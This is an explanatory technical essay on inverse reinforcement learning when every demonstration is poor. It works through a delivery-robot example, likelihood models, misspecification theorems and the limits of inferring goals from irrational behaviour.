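# Learning Rewards from Uniformly Poor Demonstrations, and How Far Preference-Based Evaluation Can Be Trusted

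## Rewards, demonstrations and preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. IRL methods usually take a set of demonstrations, which are recorded attempts at a task, and infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable it is. A machine can then look for behaviour that scores well under the rule. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator does the task fairly well, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, still treats suboptimal demonstrators as one of the field's central concerns.

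Suppose instead that a person has a goal but does the task badly in every recording. A machine that learns from these recordings must infer the goal without being told it explicitly, pursue it more skilfully than the person could, and report how sure it is of the result.

People can demonstrate a task badly even when they understand its goal. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick and have to switch modes to move different axes. Even competent operators produce slow recordings that are broken into segments. The researchers trained a real arm using a learned measure of progress towards the goal, instead of having it copy the operators' movements. It finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for plain imitation. However, this method relies on the operators having reached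 the goal, even if slowly. In many tasks, doing well means balancing several things, and none of the recordings gets that balance right, so there is no comparable success to learn from.

### Decision processes, returns and features

Researchers pose the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step when outcomes depend partly on chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of starting in each state, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. An MDP also defines what counts as doing well, through a reward function R(s) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action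 in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that someone recorded.

The return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward, Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ), where t counts the steps. The return of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives R and searches for the policy with the highest return. In the standard form of IRL, it has everything except R, the true reward, which expresses what the demonstrator wants. The machine infers a learned reward, which may differ from the true reward.

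A reward for each of thousands of states is a great deal to infer, so a common simplification cuts it down to a handful of numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert as someone who maximizes a weighted sum of known features. They had in mind tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade the various requirements off against each other. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, then

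R(s) = w · φ(s),

where the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". Adding and averaging leave the weights untouched, so the return of a policy becomes

J(π) = w · μ(π), with μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

Here E is the average over trajectories, and μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, which are the average amounts of each feature the policy accumulates over a run. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same return whatever the weights are. Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the linear form doesn't limit expressiveness, since a feature may itself be a complicated function of the state. But whoever chooses the features must then cover everything the user cares about, because no choice of weights can express something that no feature records.

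A delivery robot is a simple example that can be worked through by hand. Its user cares about two features, parcels delivered and collisions. There is no discounting, so the feature counts of a run are two whole numbers. The true reward is 0.8 for each delivery and −0.6 for each collision, so w = (0.8, −0.6). Someone steers the robot through three runs, A, B and C. P and Q are outcomes that the robot could produce but nobody has demonstrated.

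| Outcome | Parcels delivered | Collisions | True return | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | yes |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 | yes |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 | yes |
| P | 5 | 4 | 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 | no |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 2.4 − 0.0 = 2.4 | no |

Suppose Q is the best the robot can do. P brings in two more parcels than Q, which adds 1.6 to its return, but its four collisions subtract 2.4, so Q's return is higher by 0.8. The learner has the counts for A, B and C but never the column of returns.

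### Learning from behaviour and learning from judgements

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* does this by fitting a policy to the demonstrated actions, without inferring their purpose. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts it with IRL, which uses the demonstrations to recover a reward function that the machine can apply in new situations. The difference matters more than usual when the demonstrator is poor, because a policy that faithfully copies bad driving will also drive badly, whereas the right reward function would let the machine plan a better route.

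In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The classical algorithms start with a candidate reward, then repeatedly solve the MDP to find the behaviour it favours, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference.

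A person who cannot perform a task may still be able to judge a performance. In reward learning from preferences, someone compares two trajectories and says which is better, and that judgement is called a preference label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this older approach up to deep neural networks. Raters compared video clips one or two seconds long. One network learned to predict their choices from an estimated reward, a second learned a policy that scored well on that estimate, and the raters then compared new clips of the policy. With about an hour of a person's time, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognize good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, which describes the poor demonstrator's position quite well. The robot's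 operator, whose best run was C, can presumably still tell that C went better than A. Ranking methods use such judgements by attaching preference labels to the poor demonstrations themselves.

### Two models of human choice

To learn from either kind of data, an algorithm needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a person would have made the observed choices if R were the true reward function. Most algorithms use one of two formulas for this likelihood.

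For demonstrations, the usual choice is the softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. In state s the demonstrator picks action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the optimal Q-value under R, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in s and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β ≥ 0, which Brown and Niekum write as c, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach optimality as β grows. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of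 these probabilities over every recorded state and action.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a form of noisy optimality, and reports that most IRL algorithms assume either perfect optimality, the softmax model, or maximum causal entropy, a close relative that applies a softmax to a modified Q-value. The formula fits a bad demonstrator poorly in two ways. First, Q is calculated assuming optimal play from the next step onwards, so the model treats a clumsy operator as choosing each move as though the rest of the run would be flawless. Second, the likelihood is a product over steps, which treats errors as independent, whereas a joystick that always pulls to the left may cause the operator to clip the same door frame on every run.

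For preference labels the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Writing τ₁ ≻ τ₂ for "the labeller prefers τ₁ to τ₂" and R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ under R, it reads

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | R) = exp(β R(τ₁)) / [exp(β R(τ₁)) + exp(β R(τ₂))].

Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)])), a logistic function that depends on the two trajectories only through the difference in their returns. In the delivery example, C's return is 1.4 higher than A's, so a labeller with β = 1 prefers C to A about 80% of the time. C's return is only 0.6 higher than B's, so the same labeller prefers C to B about 65% of the time. With β = 5, these probabilities rise to 99.9% and 95%.

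Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. Under this assumption, the rater picks the option with the higher reward at most 95% of the time.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses both formulas and writes β for a different quantity in each. In the softmax model β describes how well someone acts, while in the Bradley–Terry model it describes how well someone judges. The same person can easily act poorly and judge well, which is most of the reason to hope that preferences will help. Preferences also require much less computation. Testing a candidate reward against demonstrations means solving the MDP for its Q-values, while testing it against preference labels takes only the return of each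 labelled trajectory, which is a sum.

The designer usually chooses β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian IRL methods, which infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, still require someone to set β by hand. On the preference side, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that the commonly used Bradley–Terry model amounts to fixing β at 1, and that estimating β requires a calibration reward function whose values the researcher already has. This is because β and the size of the reward appear in the formulas only as a product. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so some convention has to fix the scale. Brown and Niekum make the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, while in the delivery example the squares of the weights sum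 to 1 (0.64 + 0.36).

### When every demonstration is poor

A set of demonstrations is uniformly poor when every one of them falls well short of the best achievable return. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) measure the shortfall as a suboptimality gap, which is the highest return any policy can reach minus the demonstrator's return, both under the same reward. For the delivery robot, the gaps are 3.4 for A, 2.6 for B and 2.0 for C. There is no fixed threshold for "well short", so researchers choose how poor to make the demonstrations in their test sets. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) saved a simulated robot's policy every few steps early in its training and recorded one run from each saved version. In their harshest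 test, they kept only the nine worst runs.

Much of the literature on imperfect demonstrators deals with easier cases, such as a few bad demonstrations among many good ones. Methods for that case look for outliers and need a majority of expert runs, as Brown, Goo and colleagues observe of earlier work. A would stand out if the operator had recorded Q four times and A once, but the majority is no guide among A, B and C.

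Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do not need most of the data to be good. In their hardest setting, only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's data comes from an optimal policy, so the data are very poor overall but still contain some optimal behaviour. Because that share varies between demonstrators, a classifier trained to predict who produced an action also learns to separate optimal behaviour from the rest. The classifier does not show which kind is optimal, so Pan and colleagues need at least one answer from an expert to settle that.

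Random slips around a good policy are also easier to learn from, and the softmax model suits them well. For any β above zero, the best action in a state is also the most probable one, so with enough recordings the learner can identify the demonstrator's real policy despite the slips. A uniformly poor demonstrator, however, may take the wrong action most of the time.

Other methods learn from demonstrations that someone has labelled as failures. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) had their robot deliberately avoid repeating failed attempts. *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, a 2016 paper by Shiarlis and colleagues, combines successes and failures. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the method looks for a policy whose feature counts resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. The label determines whether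 a demonstration is something to approach or avoid. Run C has no such label, and it is hard to see which one it should get, because the robot delivered two parcels but also hit two things. A learner trained only to avoid C could do so equally well by delivering fewer parcels or by having fewer collisions.

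## What happens when poor demonstrations are taken for competent ones

Most IRL algorithms treat runs A, B and C all as successes. They look for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is a good way to act. Brown, Goo and colleagues say such a reward "justifies" the demonstrations. This search has a good chance of finding a skilled operator's goal. If the operator is clumsy, however, it finds a goal for which clumsy driving would be a good plan, and a robot that pursues that goal will drive clumsily too.

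### Where three standard methods assume competence

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm belongs to the *maximum-margin* family. It looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every alternative policy found so far, by as much as possible:

maximize t, subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(πᵢ) + t for every alternative πᵢ, with the length of w at most 1.

Here μ_E is the demonstrator's average feature counts and t is the margin. The inequality expresses the competence assumption by requiring the demonstrator to score highest. When no weights leave a positive margin, the algorithm stops and returns a mixture of policies whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. The learner is therefore guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator, which is useful if the demonstrator is an expert. But the delivery robot's operator averages 1.67 deliveries and 2.67 collisions over the three runs, so a learner that matches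 these counts has a true return of −0.27, whereas Q would earn 2.4.

*Maximum-entropy* IRL replaces the hard inequality with a probability. It assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, then picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. At those weights, the model's predicted feature counts equal the demonstrations' average. Because higher-return trajectories are more probable under the model, it can fit frequent behaviour only by assigning that behaviour a high return. Brown, Goo and colleagues accept that maximum-entropy methods cope with limited and occasional lapses, but point out that the learner's performance remains tied to the demonstrator's.

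Bayesian IRL multiplies a prior over reward functions by the softmax likelihood, so the rewards that gain the most probability are those under which the recorded actions have high Q-values. The posterior can leave the operator's goal quite uncertain, but the likelihood allows for no incompetence in pursuing that goal beyond the random slips that β permits.

### Fitting the delivery robot's runs

Suppose first that a learner takes run C as perfectly optimal. C's feature counts are (2, 2), and they are a weighted average of the counts of A (1, 3), P (5, 4) and Q (3, 0):

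C = (8A + 1P + 5Q) / 14.

The deliveries come to (8 + 5 + 15)/14 = 2 and the collisions to (24 + 4 + 0)/14 = 2, so C lies inside the triangle with corners A, P and Q. Because the reward is linear, C's return is the same weighted average of the other three returns, whatever the values of w₁ and w₂. C can therefore be the best outcome only if A, P and Q all tie, since otherwise the highest of their returns would exceed the average. A ties with P when 4w₁ + w₂ = 0, and A ties with Q when 2w₁ − 3w₂ = 0. Only w = (0, 0) satisfies both equations. This reward makes any behaviour optimal, so it gives the robot no guidance.

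Maximum-entropy IRL does produce an answer, but it is worse than no guidance. If the five outcomes are the only possible ones, the method fits the weights so that the model's average feature counts match the average of A, B and C, which is (1.67, 2.67). This gives approximately w = (−0.74, 0.21).

| Outcome | Learned return | Exponential | Probability | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.74 + 0.63 = −0.11 | 0.896 | 49% | −1.0 |
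| B | −1.48 + 0.63 = −0.85 | 0.427 | 23% | −0.2 |
| C | −1.48 + 0.42 = −1.06 | 0.346 | 19% | 0.4 |
| P | −3.70 + 0.84 = −2.86 | 0.057 | 3% | 1.6 |
| Q | −2.22 + 0.00 = −2.22 | 0.109 | 6% | 2.4 |

Each probability is the exponential divided by the column's total, 1.835. We can check the fit by multiplying the probabilities by the feature counts. The average number of deliveries is 0.49×1 + 0.23×2 + 0.19×2 + 0.03×5 + 0.06×3 = 1.66, and the average number of collisions is 0.49×3 + 0.23×3 + 0.19×2 + 0.03×4 = 2.66. Both match the targets up to rounding.

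The learned reward penalizes deliveries and mildly rewards collisions. A has the highest learned return and the lowest true return, and the order of the rest is almost fully reversed. The operator made fewer deliveries and had more collisions than picking one of the five outcomes at random, which would average 2.6 deliveries and 2.4 collisions, so a model that assumes competence has to treat both differences as intended. A robot that maximizes the learned reward would choose A every time, for a true return of −1.0, whereas copying the operator would have averaged −0.27.

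Knowing in advance which features are good and which are bad would prevent this. Brown, Goo and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner with this knowledge can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. Q has more deliveries and fewer collisions than the operator's average, so any weights with the right signs rank Q above the operator. But the method needs hand-built features, and someone has to know the correct sign for every one.

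### More poor data

An appendix by Brown, Coleman and colleagues tests whether three runs are too few, using 100 random grid worlds of 6 by 6 squares. Each world had four features spread over its squares, with randomly drawn true weights. The agent could move up, down, left or right, every move succeeded, and demonstrations lasted 20 steps. The poor demonstrations were random walks, which the researchers ranked using the true reward. They gave the walks to ordinary Bayesian IRL and to Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior from the rankings. They then planned the best policy for each posterior's average reward and measured its policy loss, which is how far its true return falls short of the best achievable.

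| Average policy loss by number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, poor demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, poor demonstrations with rankings | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL starts well and improves as more are added. With poor ones, its loss stays around 3 and is higher at 30 demonstrations than at 10. The researchers also tried a version that accepts labels for good and bad runs. Its loss fell to 0.843 when they labelled the top tenth of 20 ranked walks good and the bottom tenth bad, but was 2.111 when they labelled the whole top half good and the bottom half bad. These crude labels helped, but much less than the full ranking did.

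I would not read the table as a fair contest between two algorithms, however, for two reasons.

The experiment used random walks as demonstrations but set β to 50 for both methods, which assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator. The right β for a random walk is 0, and at that setting Bayesian IRL would simply keep its prior. The loss near 3 therefore measures the harm done by treating random behavior as nearly perfect. Bayesian REX also had information that Bayesian IRL lacked, because it received error-free rankings based on the true reward. The first row still shows that collecting more demonstrations does not correct a wrong assumption about the demonstrator.

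### Random slips, systematic errors and the rationality parameter

Random slips tend to average out over many recordings, but a systematic error, such as the pull of the operator's joystick, recurs and so looks more deliberate as recordings accumulate.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors the standard models tolerate when the learner has unlimited data. If the demonstrator tries every action at least occasionally, the softmax model is guaranteed to recover a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the best actions in each state are also the most frequent ones. How often the demonstrator takes each inferior action doesn't otherwise matter. The model of perfect optimality tolerates no deviation.

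The guarantee is weaker for comparing imperfect policies, because the whole ordering of policies must be right. The softmax model can then be wrong only about the value of β. If an operator's joystick makes them usually take the wrong turn at even one doorway, neither guarantee applies.

The obvious repair for a poor demonstrator is to lower β, so that the model expects more mistakes. The delivery example shows how far this goes. Treat each run as one softmax choice among the five outcomes, and compare the true reward, (0.8, −0.6), with its exact opposite, (−0.8, 0.6), starting from even odds. At β = 1, the probability of seeing A, B and C is

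- e^(−0.8) / 18.65³ ≈ 0.00007 under the true reward, and
- e^(0.8) / 4.90³ ≈ 0.019 under its opposite.

The exponents are the summed returns of the three runs, and 18.65 and 4.90 are the sums of exponentials over all five outcomes. The runs favour the opposite reward by about 270 to 1. At β = 0.1 the odds shrink to 1.72 to 1, and at β = 0 they are even. Lowering β weakens the wrong conclusion but never reverses it, and more runs strengthen it again. With thirty runs in the same proportions at β = 0.1, the odds return to about 230 to 1.

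No positive β could do better here. A positive β means that the operator does better than chance, but a random pick from the five outcomes returns 0.64 on average under the true reward, more than any of the three runs. Lowering β makes sense for a demonstrator who is noisy but favors better outcomes, because it stops a few mistakes from counting as strong evidence, but it can't represent a demonstrator who favors worse outcomes as long as β stays positive.

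### When a bias is informative

If the learner knew that this operator tended to choose worse actions (β = −1), the same three runs would favour the true reward by 270 to 1. The runs contain plenty of information, but which reward they support depends on the learner's model of the operator.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same effect with more realistic biases. They simulated people who look only a few steps ahead, overestimate their control over chance events, expect good luck, or feel losses more strongly than gains. The learner knew the bias exactly and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour. In random MDPs, for every bias except the one based on gains and losses, biased behaviour was more informative than perfectly rational behaviour at some strength of the bias.

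In a driving simulation, the learner gained more information about the reward from a worse driver than from a better one. A simulated driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in almost the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the learner gained almost nothing from watching it (an information gain of 0.004, out of a possible 1.39). A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise. Because its behavior varied with the reward, the information gain rose to 0.696.

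The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased behaviour with an ordinary softmax model, inference could be worse than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted walker goes to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. A softmax learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias and only a guess at its strength was enough to avoid such mistakes. However, all the people in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers knew the bias because they had put it there.

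For the delivery robot, it would help to know what the operator can do. If the operator can only manage runs A, B and C, the learner should compare them with each other and leave out P and Q. The operator did each of the three once, which matches the frequencies expected from random choice among them, so maximum-entropy IRL now gives weights of zero. These weights still don't identify the goal, but they no longer reward collisions.

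### How accurate the model has to be

Nobody has a perfect model of a human operator, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic theorem shows that, for any dataset from a task with continuous actions, one can construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is adversarial because it changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

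Their optimistic theorem says that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the demonstrator.

The error in the model is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, and warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

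They also tested the idea with people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then blended it with a near-optimal policy to get models of the players that ranged from poor to accurate. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model improved. They found a similar relationship for simulated demonstrators whose training was stopped partway through. These results are encouraging, but in Lunar Lander the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's horizontal position, and most users care about more than a single quantity.

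Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the conditions behind the optimistic theorem. The theorem assumes that one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. It also measures error as the distance between parameters, but two rewards can have similar parameters and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards order all policies identically. They prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, including softmax, some pairs of rewards have a distance of nearly 1 and still produce almost identical behaviour.

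If a reward makes every action matter very little, a softmax demonstrator with that reward acts almost at random. Reversing the sign of the reward makes the best policy the worst, but the demonstrator still acts almost at random, so a tiny error in the model is enough to confuse the two rewards. Demonstrators whose runs look nearly random present the same problem.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If the learner's value for either is even slightly wrong, the error in the reward can reach half the maximum distance. These results are worst cases over very broad classes of reward functions, and they note that a narrower class might exclude the damaging pairs, provided it still contains the true reward. Rewards with two weights, like the delivery robot's, form a much narrower class. But the optimistic theorem also gives little assurance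 when demonstrations are uniformly poor, because its bound on the reward error is proportional to the modelling error, which is large when a bad operator is taken for a good one.

### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

With several demonstrators, a learner can try to estimate each one's skill while it infers the reward. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) and Beliaev and Pedarsani's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) take this approach. A simple version gives each demonstrator a separate β and searches for the reward and βs that together make the recordings most probable. Recordings from demonstrators with a high β then count for more. This can work well if some demonstrators are good and their behaviour points to the same goal.

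Fitting a separate β to each operator can go badly wrong if all the demonstrations are poor. Suppose three different operators recorded A, B and C. Under the true reward, all three did worse than a random pick, so the best-fitting β for each is 0. Each run then has a probability of 1/5, and the three together have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. Under a reward that ranks A first, such as the maximum-entropy weights above, a very high β for A's operator makes run A almost certain. With a β of 0 for the other two, the three runs together have a probability of about 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The wrong reward therefore fits five times better than the true one, and it makes the worst of the three operators look like the only expert.

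Pan and colleagues' classifier needs an expert's answer for a similar reason. For the three operators, one reliable judgement that C went better than A would rule out every reward that ranks A first.

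## What poor behaviour can reveal about its purpose

Suppose the operator recorded millions of runs instead of three, so that the learner knew exactly how often the operator takes each action in each state. More recordings would not remove any doubt about the goal that remained. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when unlimited data would narrow down its value but not determine it. Reward functions are partially identifiable at best, and how far the data narrow them down depends on what the learner can assume about the demonstrator.

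### What a flawless demonstrator leaves open

Ng and Russell's observation that many rewards fit the same behaviour holds even for a perfect expert. A policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for 2R, or for any other positive multiple. It is optimal for the reward that is zero everywhere, since all policies tie under that. It also stays optimal under *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for a step from s to s′ into

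R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, except that states where a run ends must get zero. For example, if the delivery robot gets a reward of 5 whenever it enters a certain corridor and a penalty of 5 whenever it leaves, the two cancel over a complete run that starts and ends outside it. In general, shaping changes the return of every run from the same starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

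Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited data of different kinds. They count an ambiguity as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in use. For example, a robot that only needs the best policy doesn't need to know whether every reward should be doubled. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state, not whether a given mistake is trivial or disastrous. If the learner sees the expert's runs but not the whole policy, rewards in states the expert never enters could take almost any values that don't make entering those states attractive.

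A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Under the softmax model with a known β of 1, the demonstrator picks the better of two actions 73% of the time when their values differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much worse the other action is, whereas a perfect expert picks the better action every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax policy with known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward.

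The same reasoning applies to preference labels. If a labeller never makes mistakes, the labels reveal only the order of the trajectories. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels reveals how large the differences between trajectories are. Order alone is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a robot choosing between a guaranteed C and an equal chance of A or Q has to know how much better Q is than C.

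Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment may matter in another. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend on where a step leads, and show what happens when the transition probabilities change. Whatever values one picks for the places where the probabilities changed, some reward with those values fits all the old data. This is a problem because a large part of the case for learning a reward is that it can be reused in new situations.

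All these results assume that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator. For a softmax demonstrator, the model includes the value of β, which designers usually choose by hand.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer about a demonstrator's reward when it knows nothing about how the demonstrator errs. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the *planner* p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias, and the observed policy is π = p(R). They also assume that the learner knows π and the environment perfectly, so it has nothing left to observe.

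Even then, R could be any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π fits the behaviour exactly. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy the machine adopts, its regret (the policy loss under the person's reward) could be at least half as large as the worst possible.

A planner that ignores its goal sounds contrived, and the usual way to avoid contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. The first three rows below show pairs that anyone would reject, and the last shows the true pair with both parts negated.

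| Planner | Reward | The robot's operator, read this way |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and drives like this anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the operator does, 0 otherwise | Wants to drive exactly like this |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the operator does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do anything else, and always fails |
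| Does with any reward what the real planner does with its negative | The true reward times −1 | Wants collisions and no deliveries, and does quite well |

We can compute π from any pair that fits the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the first three pairs is π plus a line or two of code, so it is close to that minimum. The pair in the last row is two minus signs longer than the true pair. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal badly from one who pursues the opposite goal well.

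The softmax formula has the same symmetry, since changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged. This is why the verdict of runs A, B and C flipped exactly when β went from 1 to −1.

A simplicity prior would prefer the absurd pairs only if the true pair were more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. Their informal argument is suggestive but well short of a proof. They argue that a believable account of a person must include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, so π alone can't supply the detail. The most worrying result doesn't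 depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be almost as simple.

The argument is more open to objection over the choice of programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which operations like negating a function or finding a maximum take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Choosing a language built around human goals would already be an assumption about those goals.

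Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the absurd pairs near the minimum complexity. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each absurd pair has one trivial part.

### Which assumptions are defensible

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be learned from observation. They still see some hope. People routinely attribute goals to one another and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, and a short list of them might be enough for a machine.

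They illustrate one candidate with a hand of poker. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob to win, she has judged from his confident play that he holds the better hand. Reading the program that Alice follows could show which she wants, since one version estimates the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the reader has to make the modest assumption that a variable named after Bob's behaviour really represents it, and the equivalent assumption about a brain would be much larger.

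Even the assumption that β is positive is false for the robot's operator, since all three runs did worse than chance. Assuming that collisions are never good is easier to defend, and it excludes the opposite reward, (−0.8, 0.6). It doesn't exclude (−1, 0), under which the operator dislikes delivering parcels.

A more ambitious assumption is that the operator errs in the same way in every task. Someone could ask the operator to drive to a marked spot, so the goal is known, measure how far the joystick pulls to the left, and then treat the planner as known when the deliveries begin. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows a planner to change in any way when the reward changes, and this assumption rules that out. Most engineers would accept the assumption for a joystick, but it is harder to accept for a person's planning habits, because people may try harder or look further ahead when they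 care more about the result.

One can also assume only a limit on how badly the demonstrator performs, without describing how the errors arise. The work on feasible reward sets takes this approach.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour under the stated assumptions. For a single expert, these are all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods each use their own rule to choose one reward, whereas a feasible set keeps all the candidates until there is a reason to choose among them.

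In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with an optimal expert and add weaker ones. Their example is a racing team, which employs professionals, test drivers and young drivers still in training. The designer knows a limit ξᵢ for each weaker expert i. A reward is feasible only if, under that reward, each weaker expert's expected return from every state is within ξᵢ of the optimal expert's.

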